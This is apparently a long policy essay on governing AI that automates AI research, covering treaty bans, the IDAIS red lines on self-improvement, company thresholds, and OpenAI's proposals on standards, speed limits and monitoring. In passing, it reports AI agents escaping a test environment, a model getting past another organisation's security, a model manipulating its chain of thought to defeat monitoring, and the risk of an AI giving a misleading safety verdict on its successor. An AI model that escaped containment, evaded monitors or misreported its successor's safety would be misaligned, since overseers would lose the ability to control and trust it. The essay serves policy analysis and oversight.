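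Whether the 50-run search is restricted depends on Article VIII, which covers better training methods if they would "significantly increase model capabilities toward superintelligent performance or dramatically reduce the computational resources required". A 5% saving probably isn't dramatic, but a sevenfold saving surely is. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, brought a saving of about that size. But the laboratory cannot know in advance what its agent will find, and the article doesn't settle whether an open-ended search counts. If it does, the research could be controlled or banned, depending on how the Research Controls division classified it.

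The book's draft is clearer. Its Article VIII covers any change to frontier methods that "would improve model capabilities or the efficiency of AI development, deployment, or use", so a 5% saving would qualify.

So the book's draft restricts the search, and MIRI's probably does too if the agent is looking for large gains. But the search could go unnoticed, because the small cluster is unmonitored and the agent's own work would look to inspectors much like any other use of an existing model. Scher and colleagues also rely on interviews and job tracking, which are practical because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for this research. An agent can replace many of those people, leaving inspectors with fewer people to interview or track. A whistleblower might still report the search.

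This gap has grown since MIRI published its draft. Scher and colleagues thought that, as of August 2025, existing models did not obviously seem capable enough for their use to substantially advance ASI. A year later, by Anthropic's count, Claude was leading about a quarter of the company's AI research and development. By MIRI's reasoning, a treaty signed now would probably need controls on the use of existing models. Scher and colleagues describe such controls as more invasive, and their draft largely lacks them.

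### Why supporters do not rely on automated alignment research

A short pause might be enough if AI could solve alignment quickly. Scher and colleagues concede that this might work if developers had a detailed plan and were much more cautious than they are today, but they call relying on it "an irresponsible gamble with immense stakes".

Scher and colleagues argue that the first AI systems able to do alignment research may not be good enough to solve alignment for ASI. More capable systems would have a better chance, but building them means accepting more of the risk that the research is supposed to remove. Developers would also need these systems either to be aligned already or to do useful work under tight control despite being misaligned. Scher and colleagues think both are unlikely, and that it would be hard to know whether developers had achieved either. In Persuasion, Miotti adds that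 AI's abilities are improving much faster than people's understanding of it, and cites Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying that people understand maybe 3% of what happens inside AI models.

Relying on AI to solve alignment is circular only if an AI capable of solving it is also dangerous enough to need the solution first. Nobody knows whether this is true. Anthropic's study of automated researchers, which appeared after MIRI's draft, suggests that fairly safe systems can do at least the alignment work whose results can be reliably tested.

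### Countries that stay out

By its supporters' own logic, the ban fails if a single country outside it builds ASI. MIRI replied in November 2025 that a coalition can succeed without every country if it controls the supply of chips. American companies design most AI chips, Taiwan's TSMC makes nearly all of the processors, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced machines for producing them. The coalition could cut off outsiders, whose existing chips would gradually wear out. Members would get access to supervised computing power, and their citizens would be barred from helping with banned research anywhere.

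If credible evidence showed that a country was building ASI anyway, treaty members could impose sanctions, then hack the project to sabotage it, and as a last resort destroy the hardware by military force. MIRI argues that governments that understood the threat might use force even without a treaty, and that the draft treaty gives them other options to try first.

MIRI admits that a few researchers moving abroad could greatly help a project outside the coalition, and that better algorithms developed there might eventually cancel out the coalition's advantage in chips. It expects that a country with few chips would need many years to do this. AI agents might shorten that time, though they need chips too.

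Scher and colleagues acknowledge that sanctions did not stop North Korea from developing nuclear weapons after it left the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The world has lived with that failure, but supporters of the ban do not think it could live with a failure to stop a country from building ASI. The draft treaty's members also agree not to treat a measured strike as an act of aggression, but a country that never signed has not agreed to this and might retaliate as it would against any other attack.

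### Policing ideas

Scher and colleagues accept that restricting research is "normally a bad idea", but argue that the alternative is worse. If algorithms keep improving, ordinary computers will eventually be powerful enough to train dangerous AI, and governments would have to monitor those computers instead.

Proponents of a ban cite the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which made information about nuclear weapons secret by default. American courts have never settled whether the law can cover ideas that private citizens come up with. The government sued in 1979 to stop *The Progressive* from printing the "secret" of the hydrogen bomb, but then dropped the case. AI knowledge would be harder to contain. MIRI estimates that about 5,000 researchers work at the top AI companies, 70,000 people attend the main conferences, and millions have basic technical knowledge of AI. It is also unclear exactly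 what governments would forbid, and *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026), which builds on MIRI's draft treaty, leaves that question open.

A government could also abuse the power to track researchers and decide what they may publish. Scher and colleagues reply that the present course is more dangerous, because an ASI that obeyed its makers might give one to ten people control over the most powerful technology ever built. They only sketch safeguards against abuse, such as narrow legal powers and shared control.

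### Lost benefits

The halt might last decades. Existing models would stay in use, and research on specific applications such as drug discovery could continue, but the world would give up any benefits that better general-purpose AI might have brought.

The argument for a long halt depends on how bad the worst outcome could be. In the previous section's invented figures, the world loses 10,000 units if the handoff fails and 5 units for each year of waiting. A 20-year halt would then lose 100 units, and would make up for that loss if it reduced the chance of failure by just one percentage point. If the worst outcome were a loss of 1,000 units, the halt would have to reduce the chance by ten points. People who doubt that AI could cause extinction can therefore reject a long halt without being careless about risk.

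The think tank IFP (the Institute for Progress) argues that governments could pace automated AI research instead of banning it, by moving computing power and staff into safety work or into spreading existing AI when the research crosses a threshold. AI might then still improve much faster than it does today. Scher and colleagues object to any plan that waits for models to reach a dangerous level, because nobody can reliably predict when one will.

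### Whether safety research could continue

Neither draft bans alignment research as such, and MIRI expects the world to do a great deal of it during the halt. Researchers could study existing models and run small experiments freely. Anthropic's experiments on repairing small models would probably remain legal.

Larger experiments would be harder to run, because researchers could use only approved training techniques above 10²² FLOP. A new alignment method would need the agency's permission or an exception at that scale. Some methods would also be difficult to classify, because training that makes a model follow instructions more reliably may also make it more capable. The book's draft restricts any improvement in capability, so it would cover more of this work than MIRI's draft.

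The ban would also stop researchers from testing their methods on models more capable than those that already exist. Supporters intend this, but it makes their condition for ending the ban hard to meet. The years of success they want to see would come from weaker models than those governments would then allow, so someone would still have to judge whether the results carried over. Scher and colleagues suggest that a cautious, globally monitored project could follow the halt. Its researchers would have to make the same judgment about their first more capable model, though they would have had more time to prepare.

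## The case for red lines on AI systems that improve themselves

Unlike a treaty ban, red lines would let developers keep training more capable models, provided their systems never do a few specific things. In most proposals, one of those things is improving themselves without human involvement.

The best-known version comes from the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists. Four computer scientists convened the first meeting: Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao, both winners of the Turing Award (computing's highest honour); Stuart Russell of UC Berkeley; and Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua University, a former president of the Chinese company Baidu. The Safe AI Forum supports the series and takes no money from corporate AI labs, according to FAR.AI's page *International Dialogues on AI Safety*.

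### What the scientists signed

The first dialogue took place at Ditchley Park, near Oxford, in October 2023. Its 19 signatories wanted governments to define red lines and to be able to shut down any AI system that crossed one, along with every copy of it. Their statement, which appears in CHAI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023), did not specify where the lines should be.

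The second of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), held in Beijing in March 2024, proposed five red lines. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) would forbid AI systems to seek undue power, to help substantially with designing weapons of mass destruction, to carry out seriously damaging cyberattacks on their own, or to mislead their designers or regulators about any of this. The remaining red line rules out any system that can "copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance". It also covers creating "new AI systems of similar or greater abilities", so a model that builds its successor counts as improving itself.

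Geoffrey Hinton, another Turing Award winner, signed in Beijing. So did the chief executive of the Chinese developer Zhipu AI and the head of research at ByteDance, but FAR.AI's list of the Beijing signatories has nobody from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. (An Anthropic researcher, Sam Bowman, signed the next statement.)

The third dialogue, in Venice in September 2024, dealt with enforcement. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) proposed an international body to bring together national AI safety authorities. The body would ensure that every state adopted a minimum set of precautions, including a register of models, disclosures by developers, and tripwires (warning signs, agreed in advance, that trigger a response). Later it could also set standards for verifying that states enforce their own rules, and countries could refuse market access to states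 that fell short.

Under the Venice plan, developers would have to show their own government that their systems will not cross a red line. Limited testing would be enough for models below an "early-warning threshold", a level of ability that suggests a model is nearing a red line. Above that threshold, the developer would submit a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a system is safe enough for a stated use. States could require independent experts to approve the safety case before the developer trained the model further. No other statement comes as close to giving outsiders a say in a handoff. However, the requirement would be national, so other countries would have influence only through the shared standards.

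By the fourth dialogue, in Shanghai in July 2025, the signatories believed that some existing AI systems were already able and inclined to undermine their makers' controls. The *Special Edition* from Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation, notes that earlier statements had treated this mostly as a future risk. The Shanghai statement called for verifiable red lines on behaviour, meaning actions that AI must never take.

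The fifth dialogue, held in London in April 2026, was about terrorists and criminals using AI for cyberattacks and biological weapons, according to Tsinghua IIIS's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026). The full text, in Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026), calls for legal thresholds for cyber capability that would trigger testing and delay a model's release. It mentions loss of control only near the end and sets no red line on self-improvement. Companies began to report that year that AI was leading much of their research, but the scientists who had drawn the red line on self-improvement were working on a danger they considered more immediate.

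None of these statements is binding, because their signatories acted as individuals. There is some evidence that the idea has reached the Chinese state. *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024) records Ya-Qin Zhang's claim, made after the Venice meeting, that many governments, including China's, had used the statements in forming policy. However, Zhang is a founder of the series and could be expected to think well of it. I put more weight on Zheng Nanning, an academic who briefed China's Politburo on AI in April 2025. Concordia AI reports that at a state-backed conference three months later, he warned that AI in charge of its own training could develop beyond humans' ability to predict and control it.

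### Why rivals might agree on a line

The United States and China could agree on a red line even though they disagree about who should lead in AI and their experts disagree about how likely a catastrophe is. Each government only has to prefer that neither side's AI improves itself unsupervised. Even a government that expects to win the race has a reason to want this, because an AI that escapes its makers' control would be of no use to it.

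The American and Chinese presidents set a small precedent in 2024 when they agreed, during a bitter dispute over computer chips, that humans, and never AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. Campaigners for red lines also cite the treaties on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, some of which date from the height of the Cold War. The record of those treaties is mixed, since the Soviet Union joined the one on biological weapons but secretly kept making them.

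The nuclear agreement also required both countries to give up little, because neither was about to let AI launch missiles. In March 2024, the line on self-improvement seemed to require almost as little. It requires more now that OpenAI is trying to build an automated AI researcher, because the Beijing line, read strictly, might stop the company from using such a system to build the system's successors without human help. This is an argument for agreeing early, before anyone has much to give up.

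It is also easier to agree that a topic needs red lines than to agree on where to draw them. The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* (2026), a report on expert discussions, cautions that the specific red lines it lists had notable support but not full consensus. Diplomats with instructions from rival governments would presumably find it harder to agree than these experts, who had come to a meeting about red lines.

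### What has come of the Global Call

The largest campaign for red lines, the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, began in September 2025 during the UN General Assembly. The Future Society and the French Center for AI Safety run the campaign, which urged governments to reach an international agreement with "robust enforcement mechanisms" by the end of 2026. More than 200 people had signed at the launch, and the number later passed 300. They include OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic's head of information security. Z.ai, formerly Zhipu AI, signed as a company. The chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind did not sign, according to Transformer's *Nobel laureates and AI developers call for ‘red lines’ on AI*.

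The text they signed does not specify what the red lines should be. The organisers give examples on their website, including one about self-improvement, but they do not endorse any particular line and want scientists and diplomats to work out the definitions. This probably helped them collect signatures, but the difficult work of defining the lines remains to be done.

By mid-2026 the campaign had made contact with diplomats from more than twenty countries and held six workshops in five countries. The same six concerns, including loss of control, came up at every workshop. The organisers had planned for states to endorse a first set of red lines at a summit in India in February 2026 and to start negotiating a treaty, or at least invite negotiations, by the end of the year. They report holding an event in Delhi during the summit, but report no endorsement or treaty talks.

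Transformer predicted at the launch that American opposition would be the main obstacle. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan complains that many international efforts have pushed for burdensome regulation or come under the influence of Chinese companies. Other governments have different priorities too. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US China divide* reports that organisers collected more than 1,500 written submissions before one of the international AI meetings of summer 2026. Governments were the only group to rank building up their own AI capacity first, while most other groups put safety first. The United States took part at working level, and its representative talked about adoption and economic growth.

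### Testing the Beijing line

If the politics changed and governments adopted the Beijing wording, a developer would need both "approval and assistance". Approval means that a person explicitly said yes, and assistance means that a person took part in the work. Taken literally, the wording would therefore forbid fully autonomous recursive self-improvement even if the company's board and its government had both approved it.

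The wording gives these results in four cases:

| Case | Approval? | Assistance? | Does it cross the line? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI writes most of a developer's code and humans approve it | Yes | Yes | No |
| AI proposes a change to its successor's training, and a human approves it without understanding it | Yes | Very little | Probably not |
| AI agents tune a small model overnight | Perhaps, the evening before | Not during the night | No, because the small model is less capable than the agents |
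| AI certifies that its successor is aligned | A human signs off the release | People helped to build the successor | No, because the line does not cover safety verdicts |

The first case is roughly how Anthropic works today, and the red line allows it. But the line becomes harder to apply as people read less of the code. If an engineer approves 500 changes after reading ten, it is unclear whether he has explicitly approved the other 490. The Beijing statement does not specify whether people have to approve each change, each training run or only each new model.

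In the second case, the human has approved the change, but the wording does not require him to have understood it. Governments could require informed approval instead. They would then need a way to check that he understood the change, for example by having him explain to a second expert, without help from the AI, why it is safe. Doing this for every change would slow research down a great deal, so the requirement would probably have to cover only major ones.

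The overnight case does not cross the red line as worded in Beijing, and a rule against it would annoy most researchers. But what agents learn from a small model may be used in the next large one. The line would apply only when somebody starts the large training run, and starting it might be the only approval and assistance that person gives.

Suppose the agents spend the night training a model as capable as themselves. Whether they cross the line depends on how much human help counts as assistance, and the statement sets no minimum. If it is enough for a person to set up the run in the evening, almost any automated research programme would count as assisted, since somebody has to start it. If a person has to take part throughout, the line would forbid developers to leave the agents to manage a big training run overnight.

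The fourth case matters most here because it is a handoff. An AI that judges its successor to be safe is neither copying nor improving anything. If people help to train the successor and a manager approves its release, the developer meets both conditions, even if the manager relies only on the AI's word. The Beijing line on deception might apply if the AI is lying, but not if it is honestly mistaken. A developer could respect all five lines and still make the kind of mistake that worries Bowkis and colleagues.

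A red line against handoffs would need different wording. It might forbid a developer from training or deploying a more capable model based on an AI's safety verdict unless named people had checked that verdict by means that do not depend on the AI. The Venice safety case goes some way towards this, since it has to be good enough to convince the scientific community. But if AI agents wrote most of it, scientists could be convinced and still be wrong.

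The Beijing line is also ambiguous, because it limits what a system "should be able to" do. A model might have the skill to train its successor but no access to the necessary chips. If skill alone counts, a developer could cross the line by training a good enough model, whatever its safeguards. If access matters too, a developer can comply by restricting what its models are allowed to do. That reading is more practical, but it depends on the restrictions working, and OpenAI's agents got out of their test environment in July 2026.

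The example on the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* website is weaker than the Beijing line because it drops the requirement for human assistance. It would prohibit systems capable of "replicating or significantly improving themselves without explicit human authorization". Two rival governments could both sign this and then each authorise its own fully automated research programme.

Neither wording specifies whose approval counts, so an engineer at the company could give it. The Beijing line would keep a human involved in self-improvement, which is worth having, but it would give the rest of the world no more say than it has now.

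### The lines that companies draw for themselves

OpenAI and Anthropic have their own, more precise thresholds for AI self-improvement. The table compares the versions they published in spring 2025. Either company can revise its thresholds without asking anyone, so the table shows how each defines the danger, but not necessarily the rules it follows today.

| | OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (April 2025) | Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (May 2025) |
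|---|---|---|
| Lower threshold | The model helps every OpenAI researcher as much as a very good mid-career research engineer would have in 2024 | The model can do all the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at Anthropic |
| Upper threshold | An AI agent is better than human research scientists, or a new generation of models takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months | AI makes two years' progress in one, judged by the average pace from 2018 to 2024 |
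| Who decides whether a model has crossed it | OpenAI | Anthropic |
| What follows at the lower threshold | Stronger security | Stronger security, and a written case that the risks from misaligned goals are acceptable |
| What follows at the upper threshold | OpenAI halts further development until it has specified adequate safeguards | Still stronger security, and probably another written case |

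OpenAI's upper threshold is the closest thing in the table to a red line, because crossing it is supposed to stop the work. The organisers of the Global Call quote the same instruction to halt, from OpenAI's rules on cyberattacks, as evidence that companies have begun to put red lines into practice. They add that governments would have to harmonise and strengthen the companies' definitions. Those definitions now differ enough that a company whose research ran at twice the 2018–2024 pace would reach Anthropic's upper threshold but could still be far below OpenAI's.

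Both companies measure how fast research goes or how much human labour AI replaces, while the Beijing line depends on whether humans are involved. A developer could therefore exceed both companies' upper thresholds even if people approved and helped with every step, or cross the Beijing line with an autonomous system that improves itself slowly. None of the thresholds depends on who judged the next model to be safe.

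Developers in China have a similar framework, which Concordia AI helped the Shanghai AI Laboratory write. It sets red lines and early-warning indicators for seven severe risks, including "uncontrolled autonomous AI R&D". An accompanying report describes tests of 18 leading models for signs that they had crossed these limits. Laboratories in both countries have independently put self-improvement on their lists. This is decent evidence that they see the same danger, though it does not show that they would accept the same limit.

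In November 2026, Anthropic declared in a share-offering document that it had met its own threshold. Under an international red line, it would have had to tell other governments as well, and some agreed response would have followed.

### What AI researchers think of red lines

For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025. They had invited 182 to an interview of 40 to 60 minutes. Of the 25 who accepted, seven worked at frontier companies, four had done so before, nine were academics, and five came from the rest of the industry or from nonprofits. The interviews covered how AI might automate AI research, what companies would do with such systems, and whether any red lines should trigger a major response. The interviewers sometimes also read out the Beijing line or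 suggested a treaty based on it.

Twenty of the 25 respondents considered automating AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI, and only two clearly dismissed the idea that AI could improve itself recursively. Of the 20 who gave a clear answer about what companies would do with models that can do AI research, half expected companies to keep them for internal use and only a fifth expected a public release. If those who expected internal use are right, a red line that applied only to released products would not cover the models it was meant for.

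These numbers probably overstate the concern among AI researchers in general. Field and colleagues found seven of their participants by searching for papers on topics such as "intelligence explosion", and another ten through personal contacts and recommendations. People who think the subject is silly are also less likely to spend an hour discussing it. The study is more useful for the arguments it collected than for its percentages.

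The researchers were divided on red lines, and even supporters saw problems. One, who works at a frontier company, thought it would be "a nightmare" to get people to verify that they were following the rules. Others worried that a red line might block useful work if it came too early and would be useless if it came too late. Almost all the researchers liked transparency measures, such as requiring companies to report how much of their AI research is automated, and five clearly preferred transparency to fixed thresholds. One nonprofit researcher wanted mandatory reporting and monitoring so that people could make informed decisions as the technology developed.

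I think the best objection comes from a forecasting researcher, who argued that "the more concrete your red line, the more decoupled it becomes" from the danger of an intelligence explosion. The Beijing line is close to the danger but vague, as the four cases show. To make it concrete, governments would have to replace it with something they can measure, such as a benchmark score or the share of research that AI leads. A developer could then cross the line without creating any danger, or create a lot of danger while staying below it.

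Events since the interviews support this. Suppose that in 2025 governments had set a red line at AI writing half of a frontier developer's code. Anthropic passed that point by a wide margin within a year, and people there still direct the research. A participant from a frontier company had expected that any threshold set for the near term might turn out to be "not that big of a deal" when AI reached it, and would look "pretty silly" in hindsight. After one or two false alarms like this, governments might stop taking the red line seriously.

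Supporters reply that a clear line forces a developer to make a decision. A developer may otherwise hand its research over to AI systems gradually, without anybody ever asking whether to go on. A line means that somebody has to stop and either hold back or ask permission, and that there will be a record of who decided and why. Speed limits work in much the same way. Nothing special happens to a car at 31 miles an hour, but a driver who has to watch for a number is less likely to drift up to 60. One former employee of a frontier company described red lines as "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy", which seems about right.

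This reply works better if crossing the line leads to a review than if it leads to drastic action. The Oxford statement called for the immediate termination of any system that crossed a red line, including all its copies. If half the hospitals in a country relied on that system, no sensible government would shut it down because a measure of research automation had gone from 49% to 51%. The Venice statement's early-warning thresholds suit such crude measures better. They can be concrete and deliberately set too low, because crossing them only triggers closer scrutiny, and governments can move them if they turn out to be badly chosen. The red line itself can then stay closer to the real danger, with experts judging the unclear cases.

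Developers could still game the thresholds, for instance by having a person nominally lead a project that AI runs, and the quality of a review would depend on the reviewers. But if developers had to bring in outside experts before relying on their AI's safety assessment, they would at least have to disclose that they were about to rely on it, which no rule currently requires.

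## The case for proceeding under shared standards and an agreed way to slow down

OpenAI, Anthropic and several academic researchers would let developers keep automating AI research as long as people direct the work. In return, developers would share measurements of their progress and slow down under rules that also apply to their rivals. Supporters have proposed two kinds of rule. Under a safety bar, a developer that reaches an agreed level of capability stops until it shows that its safeguards are adequate. Under a speed limit, capabilities may rise only by a set amount in a given period, however good the safeguards look.

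### Why supporters would rather go on than stop

Lehane (2026), OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, writes in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* that developers should not pursue fully autonomous recursive self-improvement "unless and until it can be done safely". He still wants OpenAI to build automated AI researchers that work under human supervision, and he hopes each generation will help make the next safer and easier to control. A halt would give up that help, along with any medicines and cyber defences that better AI might bring.

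The rules have to be shared because a company that is cautious alone loses ground to its rivals. In September 2026 OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models to work on safety and security. It says the pause came at a "real competitive cost", and that it makes major safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals follow comparable standards, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). If every developer had to meet the same standards, a cautious one would lose less ground.

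Whether proceeding is better than stopping depends largely on how many failures the checks would catch. In the invented figures used earlier, a handoff brings the world 100 units of benefit and has a 2% chance of causing 10,000 units of harm. A check that caught half of the failures in time would cut the expected loss from 200 units to 100, equal to the benefit. A check that caught three quarters would make the handoff worthwhile. But checks are most likely to miss the kind of failure that Bowkis and colleagues describe, in which the evidence of safety is convincing but wrong.

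MIRI objects that dangerous capabilities are hard to predict. Supporters of shared standards can answer that developers would take small steps and test after each one, so they wouldn't need to predict very far ahead. This is a good answer if problems appear in mild forms first, as they did with the agents that broke out of OpenAI's tests, but it fails if a model can pass every test and then do something catastrophic.

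### OpenAI's four proposals

Between June and November 2026, OpenAI moved from proposing tests in the United States to proposing limits on superintelligence.

| Date | Proposal | Who would act on it |
|---|---|---|
| 2 June | A US agency evaluates the most capable models before public release | The developer, which still decides whether to release |
| 9 September | Shared safety bars for when development should slow or stop | Governments, which would set the bars |
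| 21 September | International technical standards covering self-improvement | National governments, which would decide whether to put them into law |
| 30 November | Limits on how far AI may surpass people, which rise as safeguards improve | Developers, which would have to show that their safeguards are adequate |

The June plan, OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), relies on the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing body. CAISI would recommend ways to reduce the risks it found, but could not block a release. If it missed its deadline, the developer could release the model. Developers would also give CAISI their measurements of progress towards self-improvement. Independent assessors would periodically check these measurements and look at how companies use their most capable models internally. The review of internal use matters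 most for a handoff, which could happen long before any release.

In September, OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI* argued for international standards. Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules* reports that the company gives three reasons: national rules are fragmented, some countries lack technical expertise, and countries face a collective action problem. In a collective action problem, everyone would be better off if everyone were careful, but each has a reason to leave the burden to others.

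National AI safety institutes, which already exist in countries including Britain, Japan, India and Kenya, would help develop the standards. They would agree on how to measure progress towards self-improvement and how to classify and report incidents. Rules on human oversight would also trigger an immediate review, according to the Greek outlet Infocom. One sensible rule would require a review whenever a developer's staff could no longer explain an important research decision without relying on the AI that made it.

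A review would not necessarily stop the work. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Urges US To Lead Global Safety Standards For Frontier AI* reports that OpenAI does not intend the standards to require licensing, reviews before release or government approval of models. Governments could add such requirements in their own laws.

OpenAI's position on incidents also became stricter. In June it wanted companies to report serious incidents involving deployed models, a rule that probably wouldn't have covered the attack on Hugging Face. By September Lehane also wanted companies to notify the victims when a model under development or evaluation gets past another organisation's security and reaches protected systems or confidential information. Companies would have to give this notice promptly and in writing, and OpenAI did not email Australia promptly.

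### Measuring how capable a model is

In OpenAI's November proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*, chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman argue that people could lose control of even a perfectly aligned system if it far exceeded human understanding. They therefore want limits on superintelligence relative to people. According to News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026), the first threshold would focus on whether a developer can reliably monitor its model's behaviour, and the thresholds would use a measure called perplexity alongside other tests.

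Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and a lower perplexity means better predictions. The model reads a passage and, before each word or word fragment, assigns a probability to every possible next one. Its perplexity is one divided by the geometric mean of the probabilities it gave to the words that actually came next. If four successive words got probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/4, the geometric mean is 1/4 and the perplexity is 4, the same as if the model had been choosing among four equally likely words each time.

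OpenAI calls perplexity its closest approximation of a model's IQ. Its practical advantage is that models improve on it smoothly, whereas they often go from failing a benchmark to acing it within a year or two. But companies could compare their scores only if they used the same passages, kept those passages out of their training data and corrected for the different ways their models split up words.

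A bigger problem is that perplexity can miss the skills that matter for automated research. Chan and colleagues point out that developers may be able to keep improving a model through further training after the main run. That could make it a much better researcher without improving its perplexity. Perplexity is also a poor way to compare AI with people, because language models have been better than people at guessing the next word for years. It might help rank models against one another, but Altman and Brockman want a limit relative to human ability, which will require the other tests.

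### A speed limit and other conditions

Chan and colleagues would give public authorities a larger role. They suggest governments consider requiring developers to report where they use AI systems in high-stakes research decisions, how they oversee those systems, and how they decide to use them more widely inside the company. A developer that reported honestly would have to disclose a handoff. Governments could also require independent evaluation before a company uses a new system internally.

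The reports would help governments estimate how fast AI research might accelerate. That depends largely on the returns to research effort, or *r*, which describes whether a growing AI workforce can outpace the rising difficulty of finding new ideas. Once AI does all the research, progress speeds up if *r* is above 1, stays steady if it equals 1, and slows if it is below 1. Central estimates for three areas of AI research range from 1.2 to 1.9, but are very uncertain.

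Chan and colleagues calculate that progress would become ten times as fast within about a year and a half if *r* stayed that high and nothing else held research back. A shortage of computing power for experiments might prevent this, though the evidence is mixed. Companies could help settle the question by disclosing how they divide their spending among human staff, experiments and AI labour.

If AI progress were ten times as fast as it is today, a law that took a year to pass would come after a decade's worth of progress at today's pace. Chan and colleagues therefore want governments to prepare their powers in advance and activate them as evidence comes in. One option is to limit how much capabilities can increase within a given period.

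Suppose a speed limit allows a developer to make no more progress in six months than would take a year at today's pace. At full speed, the developer would reach the limit in about five weeks, leaving 21 weeks for testing, outside scrutiny and repairs. The limit would still apply if the developer's evidence of safety was convincing but wrong, whereas a requirement to demonstrate safety would let the developer proceed. But a speed limit also holds back developers whose safeguards are good, and it makes nobody safer if people waste the 21 weeks.

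A speed limit would have to cover models that never leave the company. Otherwise a developer could quickly build five generations in private and release them one at a time. The limit would also need a unit of progress that everyone accepted, which raises the same difficulties as using perplexity.

Governments could set other conditions for continuing, such as robust monitoring of automated research or consultation with a wider group of people. Consultation is the only condition on the list that might give Australia a say before an American company goes ahead. Chan and colleagues also suggest running some evaluations and research systems on networks isolated from the outside world, to prevent systems from escaping or being stolen. Data centre operators could prepare ways to pause a particular research job without shutting down everything else.

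They suggest that countries share information about incidents, report early warning signs and negotiate agreements against destabilising AI development. They also want states to make clear whether and how they would deter another actor from rapidly expanding automated research. They cite *AI 2040: Plan A* (2026), by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, on both verification and deterrence. Deterrence would be a fallback against a country that refused to slow down, but it could easily raise tensions with countries that had agreed to.

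### Where supporters disagree

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, emphasized pace more in his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. The news agency ANI reported that he proposed three steps: independent evaluators stationed inside developers, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for others. Altman endorsed the essay, and OpenAI promised to match Anthropic's commitment.

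Both companies now want legislation. On 30 November Amodei called for laws requiring risk assessments, independent testing and oversight of advanced AI, according to Republic World's *'I Love Technology but I Love People More'*. Lehane wants mandatory US rules that apply only to the few laboratories building the most capable systems.

There is less agreement on who should have power above the national level, even within OpenAI. On 6 September Pachocki, its chief scientist, included international bodies among the enforcers he envisaged. Two weeks later OpenAI proposed standards that each government could adopt or reject. In July, Altman had suggested a US-led forum that would share technology with countries and companies that follow its rules, according to SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026).

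They also seem to want different things from a slowdown. Pachocki wants time for alignment and monitoring to catch up, after which developers could presumably speed up again. Altman expects that society will eventually have to decide how much smarter than people AI should become, a question that would remain even if alignment were solved. Someone could support a temporary slowdown and still reject a lasting limit on AI's intelligence.

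### Who writes the standards

The companies that gain from speed are also writing many of the proposals for controlling it. OpenAI helped found the Appia Foundation, which will turn international standards into practical criteria for assessors. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* lists eight other standards and industry groups in which the company takes part. A developer in that position could push for standards that it already meets and that its rivals would find expensive to meet, or for standards so low that nobody has to slow down.

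Foreign governments have a further reason for suspicion. OpenAI's June blueprint calls for tighter US controls on chip exports and describes American leadership in computing power as part of a safety strategy. A Chinese official might reasonably wonder whether shared standards would be another way to keep China behind.

Still, developers have to be involved because they hold most of the data and know their systems best. OpenAI has also taken some steps that go against its own interests. It has decided to publish its progress on perplexity despite the commercial sensitivity, and in September it endorsed four Californian bills, including some it had previously declined to support. These are good signs, but they don't remove the conflict of interest.

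Under a better arrangement, companies would supply the measurements and public bodies would decide how much safety is enough. Chan and colleagues propose standardised reporting and public money for independent measurement, which would be a step towards this. Lehane also wants democratically accountable standards to replace rules that companies set for themselves.

### How safe is safe enough

This approach works only if people can specify what a developer has to demonstrate. In a 22 November essay, Pachocki called on developers to agree on the monitoring improvements they need before crossing each threshold. Monitoring, where OpenAI already has a problem, is a sensible place to start because a developer cannot supervise its AI researchers without seeing what they are doing.

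Developers have relied heavily on reading a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out as it works. But Kahn reports that GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began releasing in September, can manipulate its chain of thought, and models can now complete some complex tasks without writing one. Pachocki wrote that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough "to continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". If the first bar required reliable monitoring, developers might have to slow down almost immediately.

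A monitoring standard could specify what share of serious misbehaviour a monitor must catch. Testers could check this by hiding known misbehaviour among ordinary tasks and counting how much the monitor finds. Suppose the standard is 99%, and agents carry out a million tasks a month, of which one in 10,000 involves serious misbehaviour. A monitor that just meets the standard would miss one of those 100 cases. If the company then ran ten times as many agents, the monitor would miss ten cases a month and still meet the standard, so the standard would have to become stricter as automated research grew. The tests would also cover only the kinds of misbehaviour that testers had thought of.

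Lehane responds to such difficulties by arguing that no first step will be perfect and that waiting too long is the greater danger. This is a fair defence of a rough standard for monitoring, which people can tighten as they learn, but a weaker one of a rough standard for a handoff, where people might be unable to correct the first serious mistake.

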